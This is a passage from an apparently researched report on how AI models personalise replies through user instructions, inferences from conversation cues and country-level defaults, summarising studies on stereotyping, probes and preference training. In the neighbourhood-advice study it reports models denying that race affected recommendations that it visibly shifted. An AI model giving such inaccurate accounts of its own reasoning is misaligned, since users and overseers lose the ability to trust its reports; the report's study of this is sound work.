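Friction seems better than a strict lock. The assistant could wait half an hour before placing the cake order, or accept a change only on the settings page. That often gives an impulse time to fade without blocking a considered change of mind. A user who wants a firmer lock could choose an application made for that purpose, since a developer's instructions outrank hers. Either way, she could still order the cake through another app, so the lock would be weaker than it appears. This also makes the argument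 about autonomy less pressing than it would be if the assistant controlled her savings.

### A five-day test of stated attributes

In September 2026, Akbulut and colleagues reported a controlled study of what happens when a model uses information people state about themselves. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website for paid research, and gave them a long questionnaire covering demographics, psychological scales, life events, lifestyle and hobbies. Of the 1,107 people in the first session, 999 completed all five sessions, and the analysis covers 992.

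Participants spent 15 to 20 minutes a day for five consecutive days discussing assigned topics about relationships, such as how to set boundaries. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of three groups. The model had the description drawn from the questionnaire in the survey group, the daily summaries in the memory group, and no information about the person in the control group.

The differences from the control group appear below as Cohen's d, which here is the difference divided by the variation the statistical model leaves unexplained. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

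| Outcome | Survey group | Memory group |
|---|---|---|
| Sense that the model's replies were personalised | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| Advice uptake after the first session | −0.41 | −0.35 |
| Closeness to the model, averaged over sessions | 0.08 (not significant) | 0.03 (not significant) |
| Finding the model creepy | −0.04 (not significant) | −0.11 (not significant) |
| Regret about sharing information | 0.13 (not significant) | 0.08 (not significant) |
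| Belief that it is acceptable to seek advice from chatbots | −0.16 | −0.23 |

Participants clearly noticed the personalisation, but it had little benefit for them. Ratings of the model's usefulness and competence rose at about the same rate in all three groups over the five days. Personalisation also did not make people more likely to accept impossible suggestions from the model, which was one of the researchers' concerns.

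The most striking result is the lower advice uptake on the first day. The survey and memory groups shared a set of instructions on how to personalise, and the researchers acknowledge in a note that these may explain the difference. Akbulut and colleagues also suggest that a model which seems to know a person before any rapport exists may come across as presumptuous. This explanation is hard to believe because uptake fell by almost as much in the memory group, whose model had nothing to remember on the first day. The survey group caught up by about 0.05 points a session, which would close roughly half of its initial gap of 0.39 points by the fifth day. These analyses were exploratory and not corrected for multiple tests, so they need repeating.

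One result favoured the questionnaire. After the five days, people in the survey group were more comfortable asking subject-matter experts for advice than people in the control group were (d = 0.29), and the difference remained significant after correction. Comfort with asking other people had fallen in the control and memory groups. The researchers suggest that a model that draws on a questionnaire may feel more like a machine and so be a poorer substitute for a friend, but they did not test this.

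The study is only indirect evidence about custom instructions. Participants answered questions about who they were, not how they wanted the model to behave. The researchers presented the questionnaire as an eligibility check, so participants, unlike people who fill in a settings box, hadn't chosen to have a chatbot use their answers. The study could also have missed small benefits. It had about 330 people per group, fewer than the roughly 380 the researchers had planned in order to detect an effect of 0.30 reliably. It would be surprising if following a direct request like "give me both sides" made no difference to the person who made it, but nobody has run that experiment yet.

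### How many people change the settings

These controls matter only to people who use them, and there may be few who do. No company appears to have published the share of its users who write custom instructions, choose a preset or edit their memories.

The closest public figure on how often people choose a preset style is for Nerdy, which produced 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses before OpenAI retired it in March 2026. The figure covers only one preset, and because it counts responses rather than users, a few heavy users could account for much of it. If each of the six alternatives now available were as popular as Nerdy was, about 85 percent of responses would still use the default style. There is no evidence that they are, and people who keep the default style may still have written custom instructions.

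Research on defaults in other settings gives some reason to expect that few users will set their own preferences. *When and Why Defaults Influence Decisions* (Jachimowicz et al., 2019) pooled 58 studies with 73,675 participants and found that people were considerably more likely to end up with an option when it was preselected. The average effect was d = 0.68 (95 percent confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). This means that if half of people would choose an option themselves, roughly three quarters end up with it when it is the default. The results varied a lot. Several studies found no significant effect, and in two, people were less likely to end up with the option when it was the default.

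The variation depended partly on the subject, with defaults influencing consumer choices more and environmental choices less. Defaults also had more influence when people took them as a recommendation or felt that they already had the default option. Both conditions plausibly hold for a chatbot. OpenAI describes its default style as "clear and neutral", which sounds like a recommendation. A user has probably had weeks of replies in that style before discovering the menu, so choosing another feels like giving something up.

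Users may be even less likely to change a chatbot's defaults than a pre-ticked box on a form, because they can see the box, whereas a chatbot answers the first question without mentioning that there was anything to choose. The same inertia would keep a badly fitting group default in place, even if the developer promises that users can always change it.

People also state preferences in conversation. Those who have never opened the settings page still write "shorter, please" or "just tell me what you'd do", which takes a few words at the moment when they know what they want. Low take-up of settings would therefore show that few stated preferences last beyond the conversation, not that few people state them.

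### Whether people know what they will want

A user who writes a standing instruction is predicting how she will want the assistant to treat her in future conversations, and she could be wrong.

The PRISM dataset, which Kirk and colleagues published in 2024, lets researchers compare what each person said they wanted from a language model with what the same person later chose. Its 1,500 participants, from 75 countries, first answered a survey about their preferences, then talked to several models and rated competing replies. PRISM can't show whether participants would have been happier with a model that followed their stated preferences, because the models never received the survey answers.

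A later experiment by Kirk and colleagues, PRISMX, comes closer to that. According to Akbulut and colleagues, people preferred replies from a model further trained on users' preference data, both to replies from a model given information about the user in its system message and to replies with no personalisation. One explanation is that people's choices reveal things they would not think to write down. Another is that further training changes a model's behaviour more than a paragraph of text does. The comparison doesn't separate the two, and information about a user is again not the same as an instruction from her.

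In the five-day study, participants in all groups came to rate sharing intimate information with an AI system as more acceptable, by an average of 0.74 points. Acceptance of friendship with chatbots rose by 0.47 points and acceptance of care from them by 0.45. The cause of these changes is uncertain because the study had no group that stayed away from chatbots. Even so, a user who wrote "never ask me about personal matters" at the start of the study might have disagreed with that instruction by the end.

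People may also misjudge their own behaviour. The memory group did not report more intimate conversations than the control group, but the logs show that the number of personal details its members disclosed rose faster from day to day. The gap was small (an average of 3.3 details against 3.0) and just missed significance after correction. If the gap is real, it is a particular problem for privacy settings, because users who don't notice how much they are sharing have little reason to restrict it.

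These findings concern attitudes to chatbots and the sharing of personal details, which may be unusually hard to predict. People probably know well whether they like emojis. An instruction about how to handle family decisions falls between the two, so an assistant could reasonably show the woman her sentence again after a few months and ask whether she still agrees with it.

### Autonomy and coverage

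A preference that the user has written herself gives her the most control over the assistant. She can read it, change it and delete it. ChatGPT includes it in her data export, and OpenAI deletes it within 30 days if she closes her account. It is up to her whether the preference helps her make her own decisions. "Give me both sides" does, and "always tell me what to do" might not, but an assistant that followed only the first would not be respecting her preferences.

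Coverage is much weaker. The free character allowance has room for 22 instructions as long as hers, but she would have to think of 22 situations in advance, and most people will not think of one. Someone who has never opened the settings page hasn't agreed to the default behaviour, so a developer can't treat unchanged settings as a choice.

Developers could reach more of these people by having the assistant ask about a preference when it becomes relevant. When the woman first brings up her parents and the job, the assistant could ask whether she wants a recommendation or just the considerations, and then offer to save her answer for similar questions. She would only have to write one short reply, about a situation she is already in. This would also follow OpenAI's rule that a one-off request becomes a lasting preference only if the user says so. But an assistant that asked this about every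 kind of question would soon annoy users, so for most questions it would still have to infer what they want from the conversation or use a default.

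## Preferences inferred from the conversation

An assistant can start to infer what a user wants from the first message. If a woman with a job offer writes "notice period in probation?", she probably wants a short answer. If she writes three paragraphs about her parents, she probably wants more than a list of pros and cons. Her phrasing may also suggest where she grew up, and the assistant's guess could change its advice about her parents.

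### Direct inference and inference through a group

In direct inference, the assistant infers a preference straight from a cue in the conversation. Short questions suggest that the user wants short answers, and questions about rents abroad suggest an interest in moving. The guess may be wrong, but it is based on what this user has done.

When an assistant infers a preference through a group, it first infers the group from a cue and then the preference from the group. A dialect or a first name suggests an origin, and the origin suggests a taste or a value. If the woman uses an English phrase common in her country, the assistant may treat her as a typical person from there and give her parents' wishes more weight, even though she has mentioned neither her country nor how much those wishes matter to her.

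A group default that the model infers from the conversation is harder to find than one written in a system message. A company that writes a regional default has a text it can publish, correct or delete. An inferred default has no such text, so the user never sees the default and the developer may not know it exists.

Going through a group also adds a second chance of error. Suppose the phrase identifies her country correctly 80 percent of the time. Suppose also that 60 percent of people there want their parents' approval to count heavily, compared with 40 percent of people elsewhere. If the phrase reveals nothing else about her, the probability that she wants this is:

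0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56

The numbers are invented, but they show how two reasonable steps can lead to a guess barely better than a coin toss. If she said even once that she dreads telling her parents, that would probably be more informative.

Direct inference also has problems, even for a preference as simple as length. *Do language models accommodate their users?* (2025) compared how closely people and models match the length of a conversation partner's messages. People scored 0.69 and a random baseline scored 0.66. Instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B scored 0.72, but instruction-tuned Gemma 3 12B scored 0.65, slightly below the baseline. Since people barely beat the baseline, the length of someone's messages may be a weaker indicator of the reply length they want than one would expect.

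### How a model represents its user

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through a series of layers to predict the next word. A teenager and a pensioner tend to continue a text differently, so information about the writer helps with prediction. A model can therefore learn to estimate a writer's age or gender during training, even though nobody programs it to.

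In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) extracted information about a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the internal state of an open-source chatbot. They call what the chatbot infers about a user a "user model".

Researchers usually detect such estimates with a linear probe, a small classifier that they train on the activations. For each group, the probe multiplies every activation by a weight, adds up the results and picks the group with the highest total. If the probe works on new conversations, the activations contain information about the group, but that information may not affect the replies. To test whether it does, researchers can use steering, which adds a multiple of one group's weights to the activations while the model is writing, and see whether the reply changes.

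Researchers can also check what a model infers about a user by measuring surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to a word. They add an unfinished sentence such as "I think the race of this user is" and compare the surprisal of each possible next word. The group with the lowest surprisal is the model's best guess.

Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, used all of these methods to test whether stereotypes affect a model's estimate of its user. They built 14,000 conversations from templates and ran them on three small open models, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B. The simulated user either stated their demographic group or just said hello, then asked six questions about food, drinks, hobbies or character traits. Some topics were neutral, such as bread, while others were stereotypically associated with a group, such as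 miso soup with Asian users.

When the user had not stated a race but asked about stereotypically Asian things, the probe classified the user as Asian in 98.8 percent of Gemma's conversations, compared with 7.4 percent after neutral topics. For Llama, the figures were 24.6 percent and zero. These inferences were mostly not visible in the models' answers. When the user asked directly about their own race, gender, age or status, the models named the stereotyped group at most 2 percent of the time. But when a user asked Llama for a story about attending a festival from their own culture, it wrote about Korean street food and K-pop.

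Stating a group helped, but the probes still sometimes predicted a different one. For several combinations of stated and stereotyped groups, including all those with white or non-binary users, Gemma's probe predicted the stereotyped group more often (56 to 74 percent) than the stated one (24 to 39 percent). Llama's probe predicted the wrong gender up to 38.6 percent of the time. For example, a model could represent a user as a woman after he said he was a man and then asked about clothing design.

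Most conversations contain far fewer than six stereotyped questions in a row. The probes for Llama and Gemma also tended to classify users as children after neutral conversations, although nothing in those conversations suggested it. The comparison between neutral and stereotyped topics is therefore more reliable than any single percentage.

It was apparently easier to steer a model towards a different group than to stop it from guessing one. When Neplenbroek and colleagues steered the models towards the group the user had stated, that group had the lowest surprisal in more than 77 percent of conversations, and for many groups in all of them. Steering too strongly reduced the reply to repetitions of the group's name. Steering towards "no information" generally failed, and the models mentioned the stereotyped group even more often in answers to indirect questions.

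### University and neighbourhood advice in 2024

In *Stereotype or Personalization?* (2024), Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues tested how such guesses affect advice. They sent about 120,000 artificial requests to seven OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta models, all since replaced by newer ones. The simulated users asked which American universities to consider, or where to live in New York, Los Angeles or Chicago. Some gave no hint of their race. Others wrote in a dialect, mentioned an activity or organisation associated with a racial group, or added a sentence such as "keep in mind, I am Black".

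The researchers then looked up what share of the people studying or living in the recommended places were of the user's race. Stating a race raised this share considerably for everyone except white users. Mentioning an activity or organisation associated with a race raised it less, but consistently. Dialect barely affected the recommendations, but it affected the reasons given for them. Users with identical transport needs read that a neighbourhood was "chef-friendly" if they wrote in a Hispanic dialect and "foodie-friendly" if they wrote in an Asian one.

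After each recommendation, the simulated user asked whether race had influenced it. The table gives the average percentage of Black residents in the neighbourhoods that four of the models recommended to Black users.

| Model | User gave no hint of race | Model said race played no part | Model said race played a part |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 13.1 | 15.1 | 37.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.5 | 17.1 | 36.5 |
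| Llama 3.1 405B | 8.9 | 12.4 | 46.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 11.3 | 17.8 | 46.8 |

The models reported that race had influenced their recommendations in the cases with the largest shifts, most of which came after users explicitly stated their race. Even when the models reported not using race, their recommendations differed significantly from those for users who had revealed nothing. When a user had only hinted at a race, the models reported its influence at most 7.7 percent of the time.

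Users can't tell from the recommendations alone which kind of inference produced them. A student who volunteers with an organisation serving Black communities may want a university where she can continue that work. A model that recommends a historically Black university could be drawing directly on her interests, or it could have guessed her race and then applied a stereotype. The models' denials would not have helped her tell which it had done.

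### Earlier conversations and factual questions

The best neighbourhood depends partly on taste, so some adaptation is reasonable when an assistant recommends one. Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, instead used questions whose answers should be the same for everyone, such as whether a symptom needs a doctor. The questions covered medical symptoms, legal rights, eligibility for government benefits, politically charged facts and starting salaries.

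For the cues, the researchers used the 8,011 real conversations in the PRISM dataset, whose participants had also given their demographic details. They added each question to the end of each conversation, as though the same user had asked it next, and gave the combined text to Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B. For most questions they measured the probability of "yes" and "no", and for salary questions they asked for a number.

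Llama 3 answered a little under half of the medical questions significantly differently for Black and white users. Both models were less likely to tell women and non-binary people that they qualified for benefits. The models were also less likely to advise older users to see a doctor about the same symptoms, and suggested lower salaries for them.

These effects may be smaller than the share of affected questions suggests. With thousands of conversations per question, even a tiny difference can be statistically significant. Kearney and colleagues also selected the medical and legal questions on which the models were least certain, so those answers were unusually easy to shift. The largest average difference in salary was just over $400.

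The cause is uncertain too. Much of PRISM consists of conversations about values or controversial subjects, and some participants may have stated their identity outright. The researchers controlled for the type of conversation but did not analyse which features of the conversations influenced the models. An older user may have received different advice because of what he talked about, not because the model inferred his age. That would still be a fault, since neither his age nor his earlier conversation should determine whether he is told he needs a doctor.

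### One group, different cues

Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, tested whether it matters which cue researchers use to represent a group. They extended the medical, legal and salary questions from Kearney's study and created 14.8 million prompts. Each signalled that the user was Black or white, or male or female, through a first name, an earlier conversation or an explicit label. For race, they also translated the questions into African American English. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and the much newer GPT-5.2.

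For each question, the researchers measured how far each cue moved the model's answer from the one it gave without a cue, then calculated how strongly these shifts correlated between cues. Different lists of names produced almost identical shifts (a correlation of about 0.99), but the shifts from dialect had an average correlation of only 0.49 with those from other cues for the same race. The shifts from Black and white versions of the same cue had a correlation of 0.98. The type of cue therefore affected the pattern of answers more than the race it signalled.

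Conclusions about bias also changed with the cue. In eight of the nine combinations of model and question type, Black users appeared to get more favourable answers with at least one cue and white users with another, and the confidence intervals did not overlap. This happened for salaries in all three models. Kearney's finding that models recommend lower salaries to non-white users may therefore hold for earlier conversations but not for names or dialect. Across all nine combinations, an audit with a single cue would have contradicted the majority of cues 32.4 percent of the time for race and 22.6 percent for gender.

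Tonneau and colleagues also asked each model to classify the user as Black, white or unknown. The table shows how often each model answered "Black" when the cue was meant to signal a Black user.

| Cue | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-5.2 | OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit label | 99.4% | 99.3% | 65.1% |
| African American English | 14.5% | 9.7% | 0% |
| First name (range over three lists) | 4.7–11.2% | 8.6–35.6% | about 0% |
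| Earlier conversation | under 2% | under 2% | under 2% |

OLMo never identified a user as Black from dialect, yet dialect changed its answers more than any other model's. This suggests that a cue can alter an answer without the model inferring a preference or a group. Dialect changes grammar, vocabulary and the apparent complexity of a sentence, and a model may respond to those directly. In the statistical analysis, a standard measure of reading difficulty predicted the answers in all nine combinations.

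However, asking a model for its guess may miss some of what it has inferred. In Neplenbroek's experiment, models that almost never named the stereotyped group had activations that strongly indicated it. A probe might therefore detect race in OLMo even though asking the model did not. The guesses that models do state also matter. When GPT-5.2 classified a user as Black instead of white, its suggested salary differed by about 1,200 dollars, while the race that the cue was meant to signal had no significant effect of its own.

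### Political hints in ChatGPT

Political opinions are harder to assign to one kind of inference. Someone who says she opposes gun control has stated her own view, but guessing that she also wants stricter border controls relies on what other people who oppose it tend to think.

Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, tested whether ChatGPT makes such guesses, using GPT-4o, a model from 2024. They invented one user with Republican views and one with Democratic views. Each user had opinions on gun rights, abortion, diversity programmes and vaccination, but neither named a party. The researchers entered these opinions as custom instructions in one version of the test and had ChatGPT save them to its memory in another.

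With the second method, repeating the statements up to ten times left nothing in memory, so the researchers discussed each subject with ChatGPT at length. Even 20 messages against diversity programmes had no effect until the researchers wrote "Remember that I oppose DEI programs".

They then asked eight questions in new chats. When asked for three ways to improve America, ChatGPT suggested securing the border and basing immigration on merit to the user with Republican custom instructions, and automatic voter registration and investment in clean energy to the user with Democratic ones. None of these policies was in the instructions. When asked how to improve the world, ChatGPT still recommended border enforcement and church programmes to the user with Republican instructions. The choice of news stories showed no political pattern, and the answers about the effects of climate change were nearly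 the same for everyone.

The study also measured word overlap, the proportion of all the distinct words in two answers that appeared in both. The answers for the Democratic custom instructions were closest to those from an account with no information (0.32 on average), which the researchers interpret as a sign that ChatGPT leans left. But the answers for the two versions of the Republican user had an overlap of only 0.23, no higher than the overlap between Republican and Democratic answers. Word overlap therefore couldn't separate political adaptation from ordinary variation. The border policies are better evidence, but there are too few answers to show how often such inferences happen, only that they can.

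The user, like the committed Democrat in OpenAI's example, had not asked for a slanted answer. Any list of three ways to improve a country leaves out most of what people want, so a fair assistant could say that priorities differ and name a few from across the political spectrum.

### Voices

Users who speak to an assistant can hardly avoid giving cues about themselves, such as their apparent age and gender. In *Personalization Without Stereotyping*, Ambilduke, Brun and colleagues (2026) tested how eight models that accept speech used these two cues. They applied a strict norm that a model should adapt to these characteristics only when the user explicitly asks. Other benchmarks reward a model for tailoring its reply to the speaker's gender without being asked, so the same reply can count as good personalisation in one test and as stereotyping in another.

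To measure stereotyping, the researchers had each model choose between a continuation that fit a stereotype and one that went against it. A balanced model would choose each about half the time. The table shows four models' results for elderly speakers.

| Model | Recognised the speaker as elderly | Stereotyped choices, voice only | Stereotyped choices, age also stated in text |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOSS-Audio | 96.3% | 60.4% | 78.7% |
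| Qwen3-Omni | 88.1% | 53.1% | 85.3% |
| Voxtral | 13.4% | 48.8% | 75.7% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 0% | 44.3% | 54.2% |

Voxtral looked fair partly because it seldom detected that a speaker was elderly. Qwen3-Omni usually detected this but hardly used the information until the age appeared in text, and then it stereotyped more than any other model. A model that seems unbiased today could therefore become more biased if its developer made it better at using information from audio.

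The models also did poorly when the user asked for adaptation. When they had to choose a product labelled for the speaker's gender, they were right for 66.4 percent of women and 51.1 percent of men on average. They were nearly always right when the gender was stated in text. Models that stereotyped less also tended to personalise less, so their lower rate of stereotyping may have had little to do with judging when personal information was relevant.

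The norm is open to question, especially for children. A seven-year-old who asks why the sky is blue is unlikely to request an answer suitable for a child, but most adults would give one anyway. An exception for children would be reasonable if models could reliably recognise them, but in this test, speech input made most models more likely to give the child's version, whoever was speaking. The norm is easier to defend for adults, because they can ask for an adaptation if they want one. The test used synthetic voices and two genders, so results may differ in real conversations.

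### The case for inference

These experiments mostly tested for harm and provide little evidence about the benefits of inference. Inferring preferences spares the user the effort of stating them, and it can let the assistant adapt when the user's purpose changes. A nurse may want one-line answers during a shift and long explanations when she studies in the evening, and the way she asks will usually show which she wants. A standing instruction to keep answers short would not suit her evening study.

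An assistant can also infer preferences that users didn't think to state. If the woman with the job offer writes mostly about feeling guilty, she may want help with the guilt before a comparison of salaries. She might not have entered that preference in a settings box, or even known she had it when she started typing.

An assistant that refuses to infer anything is not neutral either. In the 2024 study, white users got similar recommendations whether or not they mentioned their race, because the general default already resembled what the models gave white users. Kantharuban and colleagues point out that other users had to reveal more about themselves to get a comparable fit. A ban on adaptation would most hurt the people the general default suits worst.

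Almost all of these benefits come from direct inference, and there is little evidence for them. In the five-day study by Akbulut and colleagues, people whose model had summaries of earlier conversations did not find its replies more appropriate than the control group did. They did accept somewhat more of its plausible suggestions in a final task (d = 0.17, not corrected for multiple tests), but this is evidence of influence more than of benefit. Akbulut and colleagues also describe an earlier trial in which access to chat history didn't make a chatbot more appealing, although users came to see it more as a friend than as a tool. The topics in the five-day study were assigned, so it could not show whether inference helps when a user's purpose changes.

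### Showing the inference

If the woman could see that the assistant had guessed her country, she would know why its advice kept returning to her relatives. In 2024, Chen and colleagues built a prototype that does roughly this for one open model. A panel beside the chat shows the model's estimates of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status during the conversation, and the user can change them. People who tried it appreciated seeing the estimates, which helped them expose biased behaviour and feel more in control. However, the prototype covered only one model, and feeling more in control does not mean that users got better answers.

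The panel reads the model's activations, which is better than relying on the model's answers about itself. 2024 models often gave answers denying that they used race, even when their recommendations suggested they did. A model that can't report its inferences can hardly comply with OpenAI's rule on explaining how it used context.

A panel would also miss cases where a user's dialect changes the answer without the model making any guess about race, as may have happened with OLMo. Users would also need a way to make the model drop a guess altogether, but steering towards "no information" was the part of Neplenbroek's method that didn't work.

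### Asking the user

None of these experiments tested an assistant that asks before it adapts, but they suggest that it should ask about the user's preferences rather than her group. Asking "Where are you from?" might prevent a wrong guess about her origin, but her answer might also lead the assistant to stereotype her. In the speech study, stating the speaker's age in text raised stereotyped choices by an average of 20 percentage points for elderly speakers and 9 points for young ones.

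The assistant can avoid this by asking about the preference itself. If the woman says how much her parents' agreement matters to her, the assistant doesn't need to know her country. Whether a question is worth the interruption depends on how much harm a wrong guess could do.

### Limiting inference to the task

A developer could also let the assistant infer preferences only from cues that are relevant to the request. If a user asks short questions, the assistant could adjust the length of its answers but not their political content. It could consider a remark about diversity programmes if the user wants help with a speech on them, but not if she asks how to improve the world. The rule in the speech study is stricter about demographic cues, which it excludes until the user asks for them.

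Ambilduke and colleagues tested whether models follow their rule but did not try to train one that does. Their results suggest that recognizing age and gender better won't be enough, because a model also has to learn when to ignore them.

Users can limit some inferences by switching off memory and custom instructions. A new chat then leaves earlier conversations out of the model's input, so they can't affect the answer to a question about chest pain, but the wording of the question still can. Only the developer is in a good position to check for that, by putting the same question to the model in several dialects and styles and comparing the answers. Tonneau and colleagues recommend using several realistic cues in such tests and reporting the result for each one, because differences in opposite directions could cancel out in an average.

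## Defaults drawn from a country or group

If an assistant's only information about the woman with the job offer is her country, it can adapt to her only by relying on what other people there have said. Someone must collect those people's answers, summarise them and build the summary into the product. This process loses information about individuals, so a country whose people disagree can end up looking the same as one whose people mostly agree.

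### Choosing a group and asking its members

Developers and researchers usually group users by country, because a product can estimate a user's country from her internet connection and the large surveys draw their samples by country. A narrower group, such as young women from religious families in one region, might predict her wishes better, but the surveys contain few such people. The Integrated Values Survey, which combines the World Values Survey with its European counterpart, has 156,658 respondents in 92 countries and territories. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) reports that the survey's typical national sample is 1,200 people or more. In a sample of 1,200, a minority making up 5 percent of the population would supply about 60 respondents.

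Opinion polls are another source of defaults. *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) uses a version of the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes Surveys with 2,554 questions on subjects such as politics, technology and religion. For each question, the data include the share of a country's respondents who chose each answer.

These surveys mostly ask people about their own views, not about how an assistant should treat them. A woman who tells an interviewer that children should respect their parents may still want a chatbot to stay out of it. Ratings of model answers come closer to what a developer needs, but the samples are much less representative. Agarwal and colleagues note that over 40 percent of the 1,500 people who rated models' replies for the PRISM dataset came from the United States and the United Kingdom. The other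 73 countries averaged about a dozen participants each.

Raters can also choose only among the answers they see. If every answer treats the job as the woman's own decision, raters can't show that they would prefer one that doesn't. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which introduced a large multilingual set of ratings called Community Alignment, concludes that current methods of collecting preferences fail to recover even the broad dimensions of preference it examined.

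### What a summary leaves out

Suppose survey respondents in two countries rate, from 1 to 10, how much parents' wishes should count in an adult's career. In one country everyone answers 6. In the other, half answer 2 and half answer 10. The mean is 6 in both, so a default based on it would suit everyone in the first country and nobody in the second.

Recording the share of people who gave each answer solves that problem, but it doesn't show whether the same people hold both of two views. Suppose half of a country thinks parents' wishes should be decisive, and half thinks young people should work abroad if they can. These could be the same people or opposite halves of the population. The difference matters because someone who holds both views faces a much harder choice than someone who holds only one.

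Only individual records contain this information, so *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, recommends keeping them wherever licences and privacy permit, even for tests that report results by country. Researchers can then check whether a model that matches the national figures also matches the groups within the country.

### Where the summary goes

The easiest place to put the summary is the prompt. Agarwal and colleagues tried two versions. One gave only the user's country, so the output depended on what the model already associated with people there. The other added the country's scores on nine cultural dimensions to the system message.

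A developer can also train the assistant on the group's preferences, either directly or through a reward model that learns from them and scores the assistant's possible replies during training. An early method, *Group Preference Optimization* (2023), adds a separate module that predicts a group's preferences from a few examples. It beat the best competing methods by an average of 7.1 percent for 22 American demographic groups and 8.4 percent for 14 countries.

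### A values survey as training data

PLURAL documents every step from a survey to a trained model. Agarwal and colleagues sorted the Integrated Values Survey into 59 groups of questions and kept the 41 about what people ought to do. They dropped questions about how people see the world, such as whether elections are fair, and about personal habits, such as how often they attend religious services. They then drew 100 respondents from each of 20 countries, matching each country's mix of sex, age and education.

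For each respondent and question group, a language model wrote five everyday dilemmas. Each dilemma came with one reply that fitted the respondent's answers and one that went against them. A second step expanded both replies into the kind of text an assistant would write. The whole process produced about 500,000 examples. The respondents never saw any of these replies, so the "preferences" are a language model's guesses about what they would have preferred.

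The researchers trained separate versions of Llama 3.1 8B for India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe using Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which makes preferred replies more likely relative to rejected ones. They tested the models on 900 new dilemmas. Another language model scored the replies on nine dimensions from GLOBE, a study of more than 17,300 middle managers in 62 societies. The researchers then compared each model's average scores with its country's. Training reduced the average error by up to 27.7 percent compared with strong alternatives. Testing against a different survey was a good choice because it shows that the models learned more than the first survey's wording, but middle managers are an odd group to represent a whole nation.

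In a further test, 176 people in India, Brazil and Japan compared pairs of replies and judged those from the PLURAL models more representative. Agarwal and colleagues asked them which reply was "more typical of values commonly held" in their country, not which they would rather receive. The researchers chose this wording because they couldn't recruit nationally representative samples. But an evaluator could truthfully call a reply typical of India and still be irritated if an assistant gave it to her.

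The PLURAL data preserve variety within countries. Converting the survey answers into training examples changed the pattern of differences between respondents by only about 5 percent of the average difference. Training then pools a country's respondents into one model. The test compares averages, so it can't show how much of that variety the model retains.

### How training treats a divided country

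Much preference training relies on the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that people prefer reply A to reply B depends on the gap between the two replies' rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If 60 percent of a country's raters prefer reply A to reply B, the best-fitting difference between the two replies' scores is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. That small difference still reflects the split, but an assistant that always gives the highest-scoring reply will give A to everyone, including the 40 percent who preferred B.

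DPO has a similar effect. If A and B start out equally likely and training fits the raters' preferences exactly, the model chooses A over B by odds of 1.5^(1/β) to 1, where β limits how far training can move the model. At β = 0.1, a common setting, the odds are about 58 to 1, so B, which 40 percent of people prefer, would appear less than 2 percent of the time.

Some methods also reduce the influence of unusual preferences on purpose. Oh, Deepak and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, used PRISM ratings to train reward models for Chile, South Africa, New Zealand, Australia, Mexico, Israel and Canada. They started from a "global" reward model trained on broad preference data and removed the pairs of replies on which it already agreed with the country's raters. They then gave each remaining pair a weight:

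W = min(e^((r_chosen − r_rejected)/T), 1)

The rewards here are the global model's scores, and T controls how quickly the weight falls. If T is 1 and the global model scores the rejected reply two points higher than the chosen one, the pair counts as 0.14 of a full example.

The table shows how often the reward models picked the reply that a country's raters preferred, averaged over the seven countries. The last column covers only country-specific preferences, those on which the country's raters disagreed with the global model.

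| Reward model | All test pairs | Country-specific pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Global model, no country training | 58.6% | – |
| Trained on all of the country's pairs | 62.1% | 27.4% |
| Filtering only | 46.9% | 63.0% |
| Filtering and weighting, tuned | 63.4% | 28.7% |

Most of the improvement on all pairs came from using the country's data at all. On the country-specific pairs, even the tuned model made the same choice as the global model about seven times in ten. Oh and colleagues don't regard this as a failure, because a large disagreement may come from a careless rater or a preference for harmful content, and because the model that did best on those pairs did worse than chance overall.

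That concern is reasonable with so few raters, but the size of a disagreement doesn't show whether raters made a mistake or hold a strong conviction. If people in the woman's country strongly wanted advice to begin with her parents' wishes, and the global model strongly favoured the opposite, this method would give their preference the least weight.

### What companies offer countries

OpenAI has said more than most companies about adapting an assistant to a country. It launched its OpenAI for Countries programme in 2025, planning ten projects with countries or regions as a first phase. According to Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* (2025), the company promised AI "of, by and for the needs of each particular country", but it was unclear how much it would customise ChatGPT.

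By February 2026, OpenAI was testing a version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia that incorporates local curricula and teaching approaches. This kind of localisation is fairly easy because a developer can look up a curriculum. Cultural norms and values are harder to look up, and OpenAI doesn't explain in its account of localisation how it would identify them.

It does say that governments want AI systems they can build with OpenAI. A government can speak with authority about its school curriculum but not about how its citizens feel about their parents, and it may have its own interests. The planned Emirati version that eWeek described would reportedly follow the monarchy's political line, which a survey of residents might or might not have supported.

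OpenAI promises to mark any ChatGPT reply from which it has removed content for legal reasons, to state what type of information is missing and why, and to identify any information it adds. The woman would learn that OpenAI had removed something from her answer because of a local law, but she might not learn that the advice gave more weight to her parents than a foreign user's advice would give to theirs, because a change of emphasis needn't add or remove any information.

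Agarwal and colleagues cite earlier research which found that models built for particular regions were often fluent in the local language but still reflected American values.

### The case for group defaults

Without a group default, an assistant has to answer the woman's first message using the general default, which leaned towards individualism in Jeripity Venkata's test. In a country where most people see family decisions differently, the general default is in effect a default for a different group.

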